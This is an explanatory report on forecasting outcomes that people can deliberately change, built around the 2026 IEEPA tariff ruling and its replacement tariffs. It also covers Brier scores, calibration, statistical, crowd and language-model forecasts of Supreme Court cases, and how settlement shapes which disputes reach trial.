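# Forecasting outcomes that strategic human actors can deliberately change

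## What is being forecast, and who can change it

Forecasting means stating how likely an event is before anyone can know whether it will happen. This report covers strategic outcomes, which at least one person with an interest in them can deliberately change before they are final. For example, a judge rules after both sides have argued, a negotiation ends when somebody gives way, and an attacker picks the spot where the defence looks weak. Eclipses and frosts are not strategic outcomes, because they happen regardless of what anyone wants.

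Insurers, litigants, investors and intelligence services regularly forecast strategic outcomes, and many have recently begun asking AI systems to help. Past cases provide information about these outcomes, often a lot, but the people in the next case also know about those past cases and can act differently.

### The tariff ruling and its aftermath

In 2025 President Trump taxed imports from almost every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that allows a president to "regulate" importation after declaring a national emergency. Importers paid 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods, and separate "reciprocal" tariffs put at least 10% on all trading partners. Several small businesses and a dozen states sued. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held, 6–3, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

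A forecaster who had given the challengers good odds was right. The forecast wasn't daring, since reporters who attended the oral argument in November 2025 left expecting the court to strike down the tariffs.

A toy importer who heard that forecast in January might have priced her spring stock on the assumption that the tariffs would end. But President Trump signed a replacement on the day he lost, which the Federal Register's *Imposing a Temporary Import Surcharge To Address Fundamental International Payments Problems* (2026) dates to 20 February. The proclamation relied on Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a president to put a levy of up to 15% on imports for up to 150 days, according to the trade news site BioPharma Dive. The surcharge began on 24 February at 10% and would lapse on 24 July unless Congress extended it.

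Section 301 of the same act permits longer-lasting tariffs against countries that engage in unreasonable or discriminatory trade practices, but only after an investigation. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation of 60 economies on 12 March, issued initial findings in early June, held a three-day hearing in early July and announced its decision later that month. The official complaint was that these economies had failed to keep out goods made with forced labour. Seth (2026) reports in *Liberation Day 2.0?* that experts called this a pretext. The new tariffs, of 10% to 12.5%, took effect at 12:01 a.m. on 24 July, just as the surcharge expired. According to USTR figures cited by the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *USTR Imposes New Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs on Imports*, the 60 economies account for about 99.4% of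 US imports.

On 25 November the administration proposed further duties of 15% to 35% on 14 economies for allegedly overproducing factory goods. These duties could cover about three-fifths of imports. Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026) notes that the administration intends them partly to replace the revenue it lost through the ruling.

The ruling still mattered. Monthly tariff revenue fell from a peak of more than $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April 2026, according to *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down* (Wiseman, 2026). The Treasury also had to repay importers, and these refunds came to nearly half of tariff revenue for fiscal 2026, according to *301过剩产能关税落地后，美国整体关税税率如何？* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin. The replacement tariffs were also lower. Erica York of the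 Tax Foundation, cited in *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries* (Rainey, 2026), put the average rate in late November at 12%, compared with more than 14% before the ruling, and expected the next round to bring it back to about the old level. An importer who wanted last year's money back therefore needed a forecast of the ruling. But predicting that the challengers would win was a poor substitute for forecasting the tariff rate, which importers needed to do to set next summer's prices.

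In his dissent, Justice Kavanaugh names five other statutory provisions under which a president can impose tariffs, including Sections 122 and 301, and remarks that on the majority's reading Trump had merely "checked the wrong statutory box". The administration had said before the ruling that it would turn to other statutes if it lost. Turning to other statutes was a countermove, an action by which someone makes an outcome differ from what it would otherwise have been, or from what a forecaster expected. Forecasters could have included this countermove without inside knowledge, as long as the question they were answering allowed for it.

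### Three ways of changing an outcome

Most often, people act regardless of any forecast. A couple selling a flat have no offers by June, cut the price, and find a buyer in July. They would have done this even if nobody had been forecasting the sale. An estimate based on the old price was sound until they cut it. To do better, the forecaster would have had to ask what the couple would do if they got no offers.

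People also react to the forecast itself. Suppose a school writes to a girl's parents that she will probably fail mathematics in the summer, so they hire a tutor and she passes. The forecast may have been a good estimate of what would have happened without the letter. But the letter was one of the causes of the result, so no one can judge the forecast from her exam mark alone.

Other people alter the information the forecaster uses. For example, a job applicant who learns that a company screens CVs with software might copy phrases from the job advertisement into hers. This changes the software's estimate of how well she would do the job, but not her ability to do it. If the company uses that estimate to decide whom to hire, she can also change who gets the job, which is the outcome she cares about.

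A weather forecast is almost free of these difficulties. Apart from cloud seeding, people can't do anything to change whether it rains on Saturday. Publishing a forecast of rain doesn't make rain any less likely, and few people have a reason to tamper with the thermometers. But a different question about the same weather can have a strategic outcome, such as whether a particular person gets wet on Saturday, since she can take an umbrella or stay at home.

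The tariff case has elements of all three. The Section 301 duties look like plain action, because the administration wanted tariffs and looked for a lawful way to impose them. The February surcharge is less clear-cut. The president signed the proclamation on the day of the defeat, so the administration had presumably drafted it some time before, probably because defeat looked likely. If so, the government's own forecast contributed to the surcharge.

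As for altered information, on Saturday 21 February Trump signalled that he would raise the surcharge to 15% "effective immediately". BioPharma Dive noted that the White House had published no document making the increase, and in July the rate was still 10%. A program that collected tariff rates from headlines might well have recorded 15%. Deliberate deception could have caused the same error, though there is no sign that anyone meant to mislead such a program.

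### Writing down the question and the moves

The first step, which is easy to skip, is to write down the question with a date and a rule for which document or figure will settle it. In the tariff litigation, many questions that sound alike have different answers.

| Question | What settles it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will the Supreme Court hold by 30 June 2026 that IEEPA authorizes no tariffs? | The Court's opinion | Yes |
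| Will Learning Resources, Inc. win its case there? | The judgment in that company's own case | No |
| Will the US charge an across-the-board import surcharge on 1 March 2026? | The proclamation in force that day | Yes |
| Will the surcharge stand at 15% on 1 March 2026? | The proclamation in force that day | No |
| Will the average tariff rate in late November 2026 be lower than just before the ruling? | The Tax Foundation's estimate | Yes |

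Learning Resources, the company the case is named after, had sued in the federal district court in Washington and won, but the Supreme Court vacated that judgment and ordered the lower court to dismiss the suit for lack of jurisdiction. The justices ruled on the tariffs in a parallel case, which V.O.S. Selections and others had brought in the Court of International Trade. Learning Resources therefore lost its lawsuit even though the Court adopted the rule of law it had asked for. A betting market with a carelessly worded contract could have paid either side.

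The word "unconstitutional" would also have caused trouble in a forecasting question. Caixin reported that the Court had found the reciprocal tariffs unconstitutional, but the Court held only that a particular statute does not give the president the power to impose them. The mistake is understandable because constitutional principles appear throughout the opinions. If a question had asked whether the Court would find the tariffs "unconstitutional", people who had read the opinion would have disagreed about the answer with those who had read only the news. Questions about the 15% surcharge also need to distinguish "announced" from "in force", because the two were different for months.

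Alongside the question, the forecaster lists everyone who can change the answer, their possible moves, the downsides of each move for them, and the last date on which each move can still affect the answer. Suppose that on 21 February 2026 someone asks whether the US will have an across-the-board duty, or something close to one, in force on 1 August.

| Who | Move | Cost | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
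| The president | Surcharge under Section 122 | A signature; the rate cannot exceed 15% | Lapses on 24 July |
| Congress | Extend the surcharge | A vote for an unpopular tax shortly before midterm elections | 24 July |
| Congress | Refuse the money to administer tariffs | A fight with the president over a spending bill | Any spending bill before August |
| USTR | Tariffs under Section 301 | An investigation with hearings and public comments | A decision by 31 July |
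| Importers and states | Sue | Lawyers' fees and a long wait | A ruling by 31 July |
| Foreign governments | Bargain for a lower rate or an exemption; threaten retaliation | Concessions, or a trade war | USTR's final decision |

The surcharge cannot last until 1 August unless Congress extends it, which Wiseman judged unlikely with the elections coming. The lawsuits against the emergency tariffs took ten months from filing to final ruling, about twice as long as the surcharge lasts, so new suits were unlikely to end it much before it lapsed. Small businesses did sue and won in the Court of International Trade in May, but the order covered only those plaintiffs, and an appeals court suspended it in June. That leaves USTR, so the question is whether one office can finish investigating most of the world's trade in five months.

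It finished with a day to spare. The investigation opened on 12 March and the decision came 133 days later, on 23 July. In that time, according to USTR (2026), the office held two rounds of public hearings and received more than 2,100 comments. A forecaster with the list in hand would have raised the probability sharply when the investigation opened, and again when the findings came out in June. Without the list, a forecaster would have seen a temporary levy with an expiry date and correctly concluded that it would expire, but that didn't answer the question.

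The list should include the difficulty of each move, because people make easy moves more readily than hard ones. Trump needed only to sign his name, and he did so within hours. The investigation took months of staff time and gave opponents a public record to attack in court. The administration went ahead with it anyway, which is some evidence of how much it wanted the tariffs. The list should also include people who can't change the outcome but can change how it affects them. Greenberg Traurig describes an "on-the-water" exemption from the July duties for goods that were already aboard ship, so an importer with no influence in Washington could still benefit by loading early.

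The same exercise works on a question still open in December 2026, whether the proposed duties on overproduction will be in force by 31 March 2027. The administration has set a hearing for 25 January, from which Marketplace infers that the duties won't start before February or March, so even a modest delay would make the answer no. The trade truce between the US and China expires on 10 January. Democrats take over both houses of Congress that month, though the president can veto a repeal. Brazil has threatened to retaliate. USTR investigated 16 economies and its proposal covers 14, so the list of targets has already changed once. A forecaster might reasonably think some such duties are much more likely to take effect eventually than by the end of March.

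### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

A learned predictor is a model that forecasts from patterns in past cases. It can be a small statistical classifier that uses the subject of a case and the lower court's decision, or a large language model trained on much of the written record. Researchers have built learned predictors for the Supreme Court for more than twenty years, and how impressive the results look depends heavily on what they are compared with.

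The natural comparison for a forecast is the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in comparable past cases. It is the forecast to beat because anyone can get it by counting. Deciding which cases are comparable is harder. In about half a century, no president before Trump had used IEEPA to impose tariffs, so the obvious class of cases is empty. One can widen it to include tariffs that earlier presidents imposed under laws with similarly broad wording. In his dissent, Kavanaugh relies on two examples, Nixon's tariffs in 1971 and Ford's a few years later, and the courts upheld both. This gives a base rate of 100% for the government winning, but it comes from only two cases, and the government lost this one.

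Forecasters had a larger reference class for whether tariffs would survive in some form. York counted more than 50 changes to the tariff system in the first 22 months of Trump's second term, or over two a month. A forecast that American tariffs would stay unchanged for half a year, at zero or at any other level, went against that record.

A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. A single ruling can't show whether anyone is calibrated. Forecasters who said 70% and 95% both favored the correct outcome in February 2026, and it would take many more cases to tell which of them was overconfident. Calibration also isn't enough by itself, because a forecaster who gives every case the base rate will be well calibrated as long as the base rate holds, but won't help distinguish one case from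 another.

The Brier score measures both qualities together. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given in each, and o is the result. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is zero, and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25. A forecaster in January 2026 might think the challengers have an 80% chance of winning, then give the tariffs the same 80% chance of ending without reconsidering it.

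| Event | Forecast | Result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Court holds that IEEPA authorizes no tariffs | 0.8 | 1 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| No across-the-board import surcharge on 1 March 2026 | 0.8 | 0 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| New Section 301 tariffs on most trading partners by 1 August 2026 | 0.6 | 1 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |

The gaps add up to 0.84, so the score, their average, is 0.28. This forecaster predicted the ruling correctly and leaned the right way on Section 301, but still did worse than someone who gave 50% on all three questions. Most of the error comes from the forecast of a surcharge-free March. Had the forecaster thought about countermoves and given that outcome 10%, its gap would have been 0.01 and the score 0.07.

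Squaring the gap also gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. Suppose an event has a true probability q and the forecaster states p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster has no control over q(1 − q), which comes from the event's own uncertainty. The other term is smallest when p equals q, so the best policy is to state one's actual belief, without shading it towards 50% for safety or towards 100% for effect. This assumes that q does not depend on p. If people read the forecast and act on it, q does depend on p, and an honest forecast may not get the best expected score.

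A good score on past cases can also be worthless, often because of leakage, which is the use in a test of information that did not exist or was not available when the forecast had to be made. Anyone who tests a language model in December 2026 on the tariff ruling has to make sure that the model did not see the result in its training text and cannot look it up. The wording of a question can also leak information, though less obviously. If someone writes "Will the president impose a surcharge under Section 122 by 1 March?" after the event, the wording reveals which of the five provisions on Kavanaugh's list the president used first, which a forecaster in January had to work out.

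A model can test well and still fail later because of distribution shift. This is a change in the population or its behaviour after training, so that the patterns the model learned no longer hold. Hospitals and banks face it as patients age or the economy changes. When the outcome is strategic, someone may cause the shift deliberately, within hours. A model trained on every use of IEEPA from 1977 to 2024 would have had no examples of tariffs, so it would have put the chance of one near zero and been right until early 2025. Retrained at the end of that year, it would have learned a strong link between emergency declarations and tariffs, which the ruling of 20 February would then have broken.

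## Forecasting the US Supreme Court: models, crowds and base rates

Supreme Court rulings are convenient for testing forecasters. The Court settles about 60 argued cases a year, publishes how each justice voted, and receives both sides' written arguments well before it decides. In most tests, forecasters predict whether the Court will affirm or reverse the lower court's decision in every case.

Whether the Court reverses or affirms is easy to score, but it may not be what people want to know. Researchers would normally count the tariff ruling as a reversal in Learning Resources' case and an affirmance in V.O.S. Selections' case, even though the ruling struck down the emergency tariffs.

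The Court reverses more often than it affirms, largely because it picks its own cases. Four of the nine justices must want to hear a case, and they have little reason to spend time on a decision they think is correct. This creates a selection effect, since the cases the Court hears are not a random sample of all cases. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, says that petitioners, who lost in the lower court and asked the justices to review the decision, have historically won at least 66% of the time. Always predicting "reverse" would therefore be right about two times in three, and that is the base rate a model or crowd has to beat.

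### Six facts against 83 lawyers

*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared a statistical model's forecasts with those of legal experts for cases argued in the term that began in October 2002. The model used six facts about each case: the federal circuit it came from, its subject, the type of petitioner, the type of opponent, whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner had argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional. The same team lists these facts in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004).

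The team fitted classification trees, which are branching sets of simple questions, to the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. Two trees predicted unanimous decisions, one for liberal outcomes and one for conservative ones. If they gave no clear answer, nine more trees predicted each justice's vote. The tree for Justice O'Connor started with the direction of the lower court's decision, and if that was liberal, it predicted that she would vote to reverse. That term the Court heard two affirmative action cases about admissions at the University of Michigan, one involving the law school and the other undergraduates. The cases were the same on all six facts, so the tree predicted a vote to reverse in both, which was correct for the undergraduate case but not for the law school case.

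The experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for a justice. They forecast only cases in their own fields, could consult anything they liked, and answered before oral argument. The model got 51 of 68 cases right, or 75%. The experts got 101 of 171 individual forecasts right, or 59%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, since a client with an important case could ask several of them. Martin and colleagues found that the majority view among the experts was right in 40 of the 61 cases that had a majority, or 66%. The model still did better, but chance could easily explain the gap under some ways of handling the seven tied cases. A bug in the code also made the model's forecasts wrong when they were first posted online, and the 75% refers to the corrected forecasts. Relying on corrected forecasts loses some of the benefit of publishing them in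 advance.

Even so, the result was striking for a model that had no access to the briefs, precedents or statutes.

### Two centuries of rulings and a fantasy league

In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) sought to build a model that would keep working when justices died or retired. They used a random forest, which averages the answers of many classification trees. To predict each term from 1816 to 2015, they trained it only on earlier terms. It correctly predicted the outcomes of 70.2% of about 28,000 cases and 71.9% of the justices' votes.

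"Always reverse" would have been a bad rule for most of that period, because the Court used to affirm more often than it reversed. The researchers therefore compared their model with a rule that predicts whichever outcome was more common in the previous ten years. That rule got 67.5% of cases right. The model beat it by 2.7 percentage points, or roughly 750 cases, which is far too many to be luck but not a large improvement in any one year. The advantage shrank when it would have been most useful, under Chief Justice Roberts, who took office in 2005. In those years the model's performance dipped against both the ten-year rule and "always reverse".

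One of the three, the law professor Josh Blackman, had started FantasySCOTUS, an online league in which anyone can earn points by predicting the justices' votes. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, analysed six terms of its data, covering 7,284 players and 425 cases. A simple majority of players was right 66.4% of the time, less than two percentage points better than the 64.6% that always predicting reversal would have scored.

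The accuracy figure people quote from this work, 80.8%, is the best result from 277,201 ways the researchers tried of combining the players' forecasts. The best method ignored anyone who had predicted fewer than five cases, kept the top 22 players by past accuracy, and gave the highest-ranked players more weight. Each method used only information available before the ruling, so the individual forecasts had no leakage, but nobody in 2011 could have known that 22 was the best number of players to keep. The average method beat always predicting reversal by about 9.5 points, which puts its accuracy near 74%. Someone who had made sensible choices in advance could have expected roughly that. Most of the gain came from picking players with good records.

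### A language model on the 2024–25 term

Blackman now thinks AI has overtaken the league. In *Justice Alito* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he wrote that anyone can ask an AI agent about a case and get a far better forecast than his own algorithm produced after hours of preparation. That algorithm was right about 70% of the time at its peak, but he gave no accuracy figures for the agents.

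In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model, on Supreme Court cases from the October 2010 through October 2023 terms. For each case, the model received structured information from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument, and estimated the probability that each justice would vote to reverse. Stiglitz then used those probabilities to simulate each case 10,000 times, allowing for correlation among the justices' votes, and counted how often the Court reversed.

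He tested the model on the 2024–25 term, which he had kept out of the training data. It got 82% of cases and 74% of votes right. In the same term, the FantasySCOTUS crowd got 76% of cases right, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). It got about 80% of votes right. The crowd had the easier task, because players could read commentary and change their forecasts up to the day of the ruling, whereas the model used only information available by the end of oral argument.

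The Court reversed in 41 of Stiglitz's 56 cases, so "always reverse" scores 73%.

| Forecast | Cases right | Accuracy | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reverse | 41 of 56 | 73% | 60–83% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 42 of 55 | 76% | 64–86% |
| Stiglitz's model | 46 of 56 | 82% | 70–90% |

The model's score differs from that of a rule that needs no computer by five cases, and from the crowd's by about four. The crowd and the rule are only about one case apart. Even the number of cases in the term varies by source. The league had 55, Stiglitz had 56, and the Harvard Law Review's *The Supreme Court — The Statistics* (2025) has 58 with full opinions.

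The last column gives the long-run accuracies that are reasonably consistent with each result, assuming the cases are independent draws from a larger set of similar ones. The margin of error is approximately 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the share of correct forecasts and N is the number of cases, though the table uses a slightly more accurate formula. For the model, the approximation gives about 10 percentage points either way. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases, or about four terms.

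Overlapping ranges do not settle whether the model beat the rule, though. Both faced the same cases, so a sharper comparison uses only the cases where they disagreed. Stiglitz's results imply that the model predicted an affirmance nine times and was right in seven of them. It predicted reversal in the other 47 cases, as the rule always does, so the two disagreed only in the nine where the model predicted an affirmance. If the two methods were equally good, the model would be right in at least seven of the nine about 9% of the time by luck. The same result in a second term would lower the combined probability to about 1.5%.

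The crowd's record is another reason not to read much into one term. Its accuracy was 83% in 2023–24 and fell by almost seven points the next term, which is more than the gap between the crowd and the model. Stiglitz mentions a test by Haim and colleagues in which general-purpose language models, with suitable prompts but no special training, got between 76% and 82% of the 2023–24 cases right, slightly worse than the crowd.

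The older models look weak by comparison. When Stiglitz reran them on 2024–25, the six-fact approach scored 72%, one point below "always reverse". The random forest scored 75% with information from after the argument, such as how long the Court had taken to decide, and 73% without it, the same as "always reverse". Quick decisions tend to be unanimous, so this information helps someone who updates a forecast every week, but not someone who needs one on the day of the argument.

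Stiglitz's separation of the terms guards against the obvious kind of leakage, but some could still have come in through the case summaries. He used other leading language models to write structured summaries of the briefs and transcripts, and the training data of any model trained after June 2025 might have included the outcomes. Any trace of those outcomes in the summaries would have inflated the score. Forecasts published before the ruling avoid this problem, and he has also been posting those for the 2025–26 term.

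### Whether the probabilities are any good

The model's Brier score was 0.17 for votes and 0.16 for cases. Stiglitz compares the score for votes with 0.35, which a forecaster would get by predicting reversal with complete certainty every time. That is a weak baseline, since nobody should be that certain. A forecaster who gave every vote a 65% chance of reversal, the actual frequency, would have scored 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23. Giving every case the actual 73% would have scored about 0.20. The model's scores are lower than these by about a quarter for votes and a fifth for cases. That is a real improvement, especially since a forecaster wouldn't know the term's reversal rates beforehand, but it is much smaller than the reduction of about half that Stiglitz's comparison gives.

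To check calibration, Stiglitz sorted the vote forecasts into ten bands and compared the probabilities in each band with how often justices voted to reverse. The average gap was about 6 percentage points. There were too few cases to use ten bands for whole rulings, so he used three, and the gap was 9 points. The model was right in every case where it gave an outcome a probability of at least 75%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get some of those cases wrong, so either the model's probabilities were too close to 50% or they were rarely that high.

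Reasonable probabilities can still produce lopsided yes-or-no forecasts. If ten cases each have a 65% chance of reversal, the best guess for every one is "reverse", even though three or four will probably be affirmed. Similarly, in the test, the average probability of reversal was about 65%, but the model predicted reversal in 47 of 56 cases, or 84%. A litigant who sees only the word "reverse" can't tell a 55% case from a 90% case, so it is worth asking for the probability.

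### Where the models go wrong

Eight of the model's ten errors were affirmances it had forecast as reversals. Stiglitz counts six unanimous affirmances in the term, and the model predicted only one of them. The five misses include TikTok's challenge to the law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. However, his breakdown by vote margin allows for only three errors among all the unanimous cases, so one of these counts must be wrong. The model also missed both 5–4 affirmances. He suggests that when the model had little information about a case, it defaulted to the more common outcome.

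In some fields the model seems to have predicted only reversals. Stiglitz's figures imply that it did so in all 16 cases about economic activity. It was right in 12 of them, the same score as the rule of always predicting reversal. In criminal procedure it predicted some affirmances, but it got only six of ten cases right, which again was no better than the rule.

Stiglitz's model did better on judicial power, a category made up largely of procedural questions about what courts may do. It got 11 of 12 cases right, while the rule would have got nine. In 2002, the six-fact model fell furthest behind the lawyers in this category. One case was about whether the wording of a statute prevented a defendant from moving a lawsuit from state to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted that the justices would affirm 9–0, while the six-fact model predicted a 5–4 reversal. Stiglitz's model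 may have done better on such questions because it had information from the briefs, although a two-case lead could also be chance.

Access to the arguments doesn't always help a model predict votes. In *Thompson v. United States* the Court had to decide whether a law against false statements to a bank regulator also covered statements that were misleading but not false. The model predicted that Justices Alito and Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction, as their record in criminal cases would suggest. Both voted to reverse, and the Court held that the law covered only false statements. Stiglitz thinks the model may have given too much weight to the two justices' politics and too little to their habit of reading statutes literally.

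People find narrow legal questions difficult too. Kirill Muzyka, who won the 2024–25 FantasySCOTUS season, told The Volokh Conspiracy that he found technical cases about statutes harder to predict than famous constitutional ones, because the justices often have no firm views on the technical cases beforehand. Stiglitz's model did best on the controversial cases that the Court leaves until June, predicting 90% of them correctly.

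Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, found a related error in general-purpose language models. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025–26 term, of which there were 59 according to *The Supreme Court in review* (Bomboy, 2026). The models predicted too many splits between conservative and liberal justices, especially in politically charged cases, which the Court often decided on narrow, technical grounds.

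All four models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the study is better evidence of a type of mistake than of AI's current accuracy. The mistake probably has something to do with the text that language models learn from, because a 6–3 ruling on guns or voting produces far more commentary than a unanimous one on the deadline for an appeal.

The base rate also helps here if one counts how the justices split as well as which side won. Of the 54 cases from 2024–25 in Stiglitz's breakdown by vote margin, 23 were unanimous and only nine were 6–3. A forecaster who expects a 6–3 split therefore needs a reason specific to the case, and news coverage of the subject isn't enough.

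### Counting votes and picking winners

How well someone forecasts individual justices' votes is a poor guide to how well they forecast case outcomes. Suppose the Court decides ten cases by 5–4, and two people forecast all of them.

| Forecaster | Votes right in each case | Vote accuracy | Winners right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna misses only the deciding justice | 8 of 9 | 89% | 0 of 10 |
| Ben predicts 9–0 for the side that wins | 5 of 9 | 56% | 10 of 10 |

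Anna knows much more about the justices, but a client who followed her advice would have backed the loser ten times.

Milder versions of this appear in the real tests. In 2002 the experts predicted 67.9% of votes correctly and the model 66.7%, but the experts were 16 points less accurate than the model on cases. Martin and colleagues attribute much of this to Justice O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote and whose votes the experts predicted least accurately. In 2024–25 the crowd was about six points more accurate than Stiglitz's model on votes and about six points less accurate on cases.

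Some votes are easy to predict but rarely change the outcome. Stiglitz's model was most accurate on Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, at 86% each. Both are in the Court's liberal minority of three, so their votes seldom decide a case that divides the Court along political lines. The model was 70% accurate on Justice Barrett, whose vote is more often decisive.

A forecaster can get many justices' votes right without studying the case, by always predicting that the six conservatives will outvote the three liberals. When the Court does split that way, all nine predictions are correct. When the justices unanimously back the side the conservatives were expected to favour, six of the nine are correct, and so is the predicted winner. The method looks bad only when the justices unanimously back the other side, which leaves three of the nine correct. Stillwell and Harrington concluded that much of their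 models' accuracy on individual justices reflected the Court's usual alignment more than any analysis of the case.

Anyone choosing between forecasting services should therefore ask how accurately each one predicts case outcomes, compared with always predicting reversal in the same cases. Accuracy on individual justices' votes is useful to people who need to know how large a majority will be or which justice to aim an argument at.

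### Forecasts published before the ruling

The Economist has built SCOTUSbot, which uses AI to imitate each justice based on their votes, speeches and writings. When it published *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* on 28 May 2026, several big cases were still pending. In one of them, *Trump v. Barbara*, SCOTUSbot predicted that the president would lose 8–1. The case was about his order denying citizenship to children born in the United States to undocumented immigrants or visa holders.

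He lost, and the Chief Justice wrote the Court's opinion. But the outcome was not difficult to forecast. Feldman recounts that a Washington Post analysis had described the administration's chances as extremely low before the argument, and that CBS News reported afterwards that the justices seemed sceptical. "Always reverse" would have wrongly predicted a win for the administration, because the government was the petitioner. Here the information about the case was strong enough to override the base rate, and both people and the program predicted the loss.

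Testing whether SCOTUSbot adds anything to human judgment requires comparing the two on the same questions at the same time. The Economist set up such a contest for the 2025–26 term with the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, whose *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025) invited the public to try to beat the program. This is fairer than comparing a crowd's forecasts from the morning of the ruling with a model's forecasts from the day of the argument.

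*Chatrie v. United States* was harder. After a bank robbery, police used a warrant to get Google's location records for phones near the bank, which led them to Okello Chatrie. He argued that this violated the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. Fourteen of the 15 appeals court judges who heard the case voted to allow the evidence, for various reasons.

On 17 June 2026, The National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) published forecasts for a pending Supreme Court case from three commercial products for lawyers, CoCounsel, Harvey and Lexis+ Protégé. The experimenters gave each product the same instructions, briefs, court record and argument transcript, and ran it once. All three predicted that the Court would reverse. Two predicted a 5–4 vote and one predicted 7–2, differing on how Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett would vote.

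The Court held 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search. The products had correctly predicted the majority's position on that question, but none had predicted the vote count. Reporters had done worse. According to Feldman, the Associated Press thought after the argument that the justices were inclined to allow such warrants, and one account after the decision called the result somewhat surprising.

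The result is encouraging for the AI products, but three matching forecasts are weaker evidence than they seem. The products used identical documents and instructions, and they may rely on similar language models, so they could easily have been wrong together. A forecaster who knew nothing about the case would also have said "reverse". The experimenters warned that one case can't establish reliability. They also asked for confidence only as high, medium or low, so there are no probabilities for calculating a Brier score.

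## Allowing for settlement, withdrawal and the choice of which cases to fight

The Supreme Court tests scored forecasts only on cases that the justices decided. Most ordinary lawsuits end before a judge decides them, because the parties settle, the plaintiff gives up, or the defendant changes whatever the plaintiff was complaining about. So anyone forecasting a lawsuit has to estimate both whether there will be a ruling and what it would be. The two estimates are linked, because people consider the strength of a case when deciding whether to fight it.

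### Why some disputes go to trial

George Priest and Benjamin Klein gave the standard account of which disputes go to trial in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). In their model, the two sides go to trial when their disagreement about the plaintiff's chances is large enough to outweigh what they would save by settling.

The formulas in *AI and the law* (2024) show where this condition comes from. Let J be the sum a winning plaintiff would get, P₁ the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning, P₂ the defendant's estimate of that same chance, and C₁ and C₂ what a trial would cost each of them. A trial is worth P₁J − C₁ to the plaintiff, so she will refuse any smaller offer. It would cost the defendant P₂J + C₂ on average, so he will refuse to pay more than that. They cannot agree on a figure if her minimum is above his maximum, which rearranges to:

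(P₁ − P₂) × J > C₁ + C₂

If a plaintiff claims $1 million and settling would save each side $100,000 in trial costs, the combined saving is $200,000. The parties therefore go to trial if the plaintiff puts its chance of winning more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant does.

| Situation | Plaintiff's estimate | Defendant's estimate | Her minimum | His maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
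| No shared forecast | 70% | 40% | $600,000 | $500,000 | Trial |
| Each moves halfway to a forecast of 55% | 62.5% | 47.5% | $525,000 | $575,000 | Settlement |
| Both accept the forecast | 55% | 55% | $450,000 | $650,000 | Settlement |

A forecast that both sides see can therefore take the case out of the courts, and they don't even have to believe it completely.

The model also predicts which disputes will reach trial. Suppose a court will hold a driver liable if his carelessness passed a certain line, and each side judges the distance from that line with some error. The plaintiff overrates her case by half a typical error, and the defendant underrates it by as much. If the case lies on the line and errors follow a bell curve, she puts her chance of winning at 69% and he puts it at 31%, so they go to trial. If the driver was over the line by twice the typical error, then with the same misjudgements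 they put her chance at 99% and 93%, and they settle. Close cases are therefore overrepresented at trial. As both sides get better at judging cases, the plaintiffs' share of wins at trial approaches half, even if the law strongly favours one side in most disputes.

That prediction assumes equal stakes. Suppose the defendant is a company, and losing this trial would cost it $3 million because the verdict, unlike a confidential settlement, would encourage similar claims. The plaintiff still wants at least $600,000. The company will now refuse to pay that only if it thinks her chance of winning is below about 17%. If it judges its cases well, it will win most of its trials, and a forecaster who looks only at trials will think claims against it are weaker than they are.

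### Giving both sides the same forecast

Benjamin Chen and Anthony Niblett tested the first step of this argument in an experiment. According to Stiglitz, they found that forecasts of legal outcomes brought the two sides' beliefs closer together. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm*, a talk on the project, Niblett (2025) named higher settlement rates among the likely benefits of such forecasts. He considered the effect of judges using AI themselves underexplored. If judges relied on AI forecasts, the parties would be bargaining partly over the forecast the judge would see.

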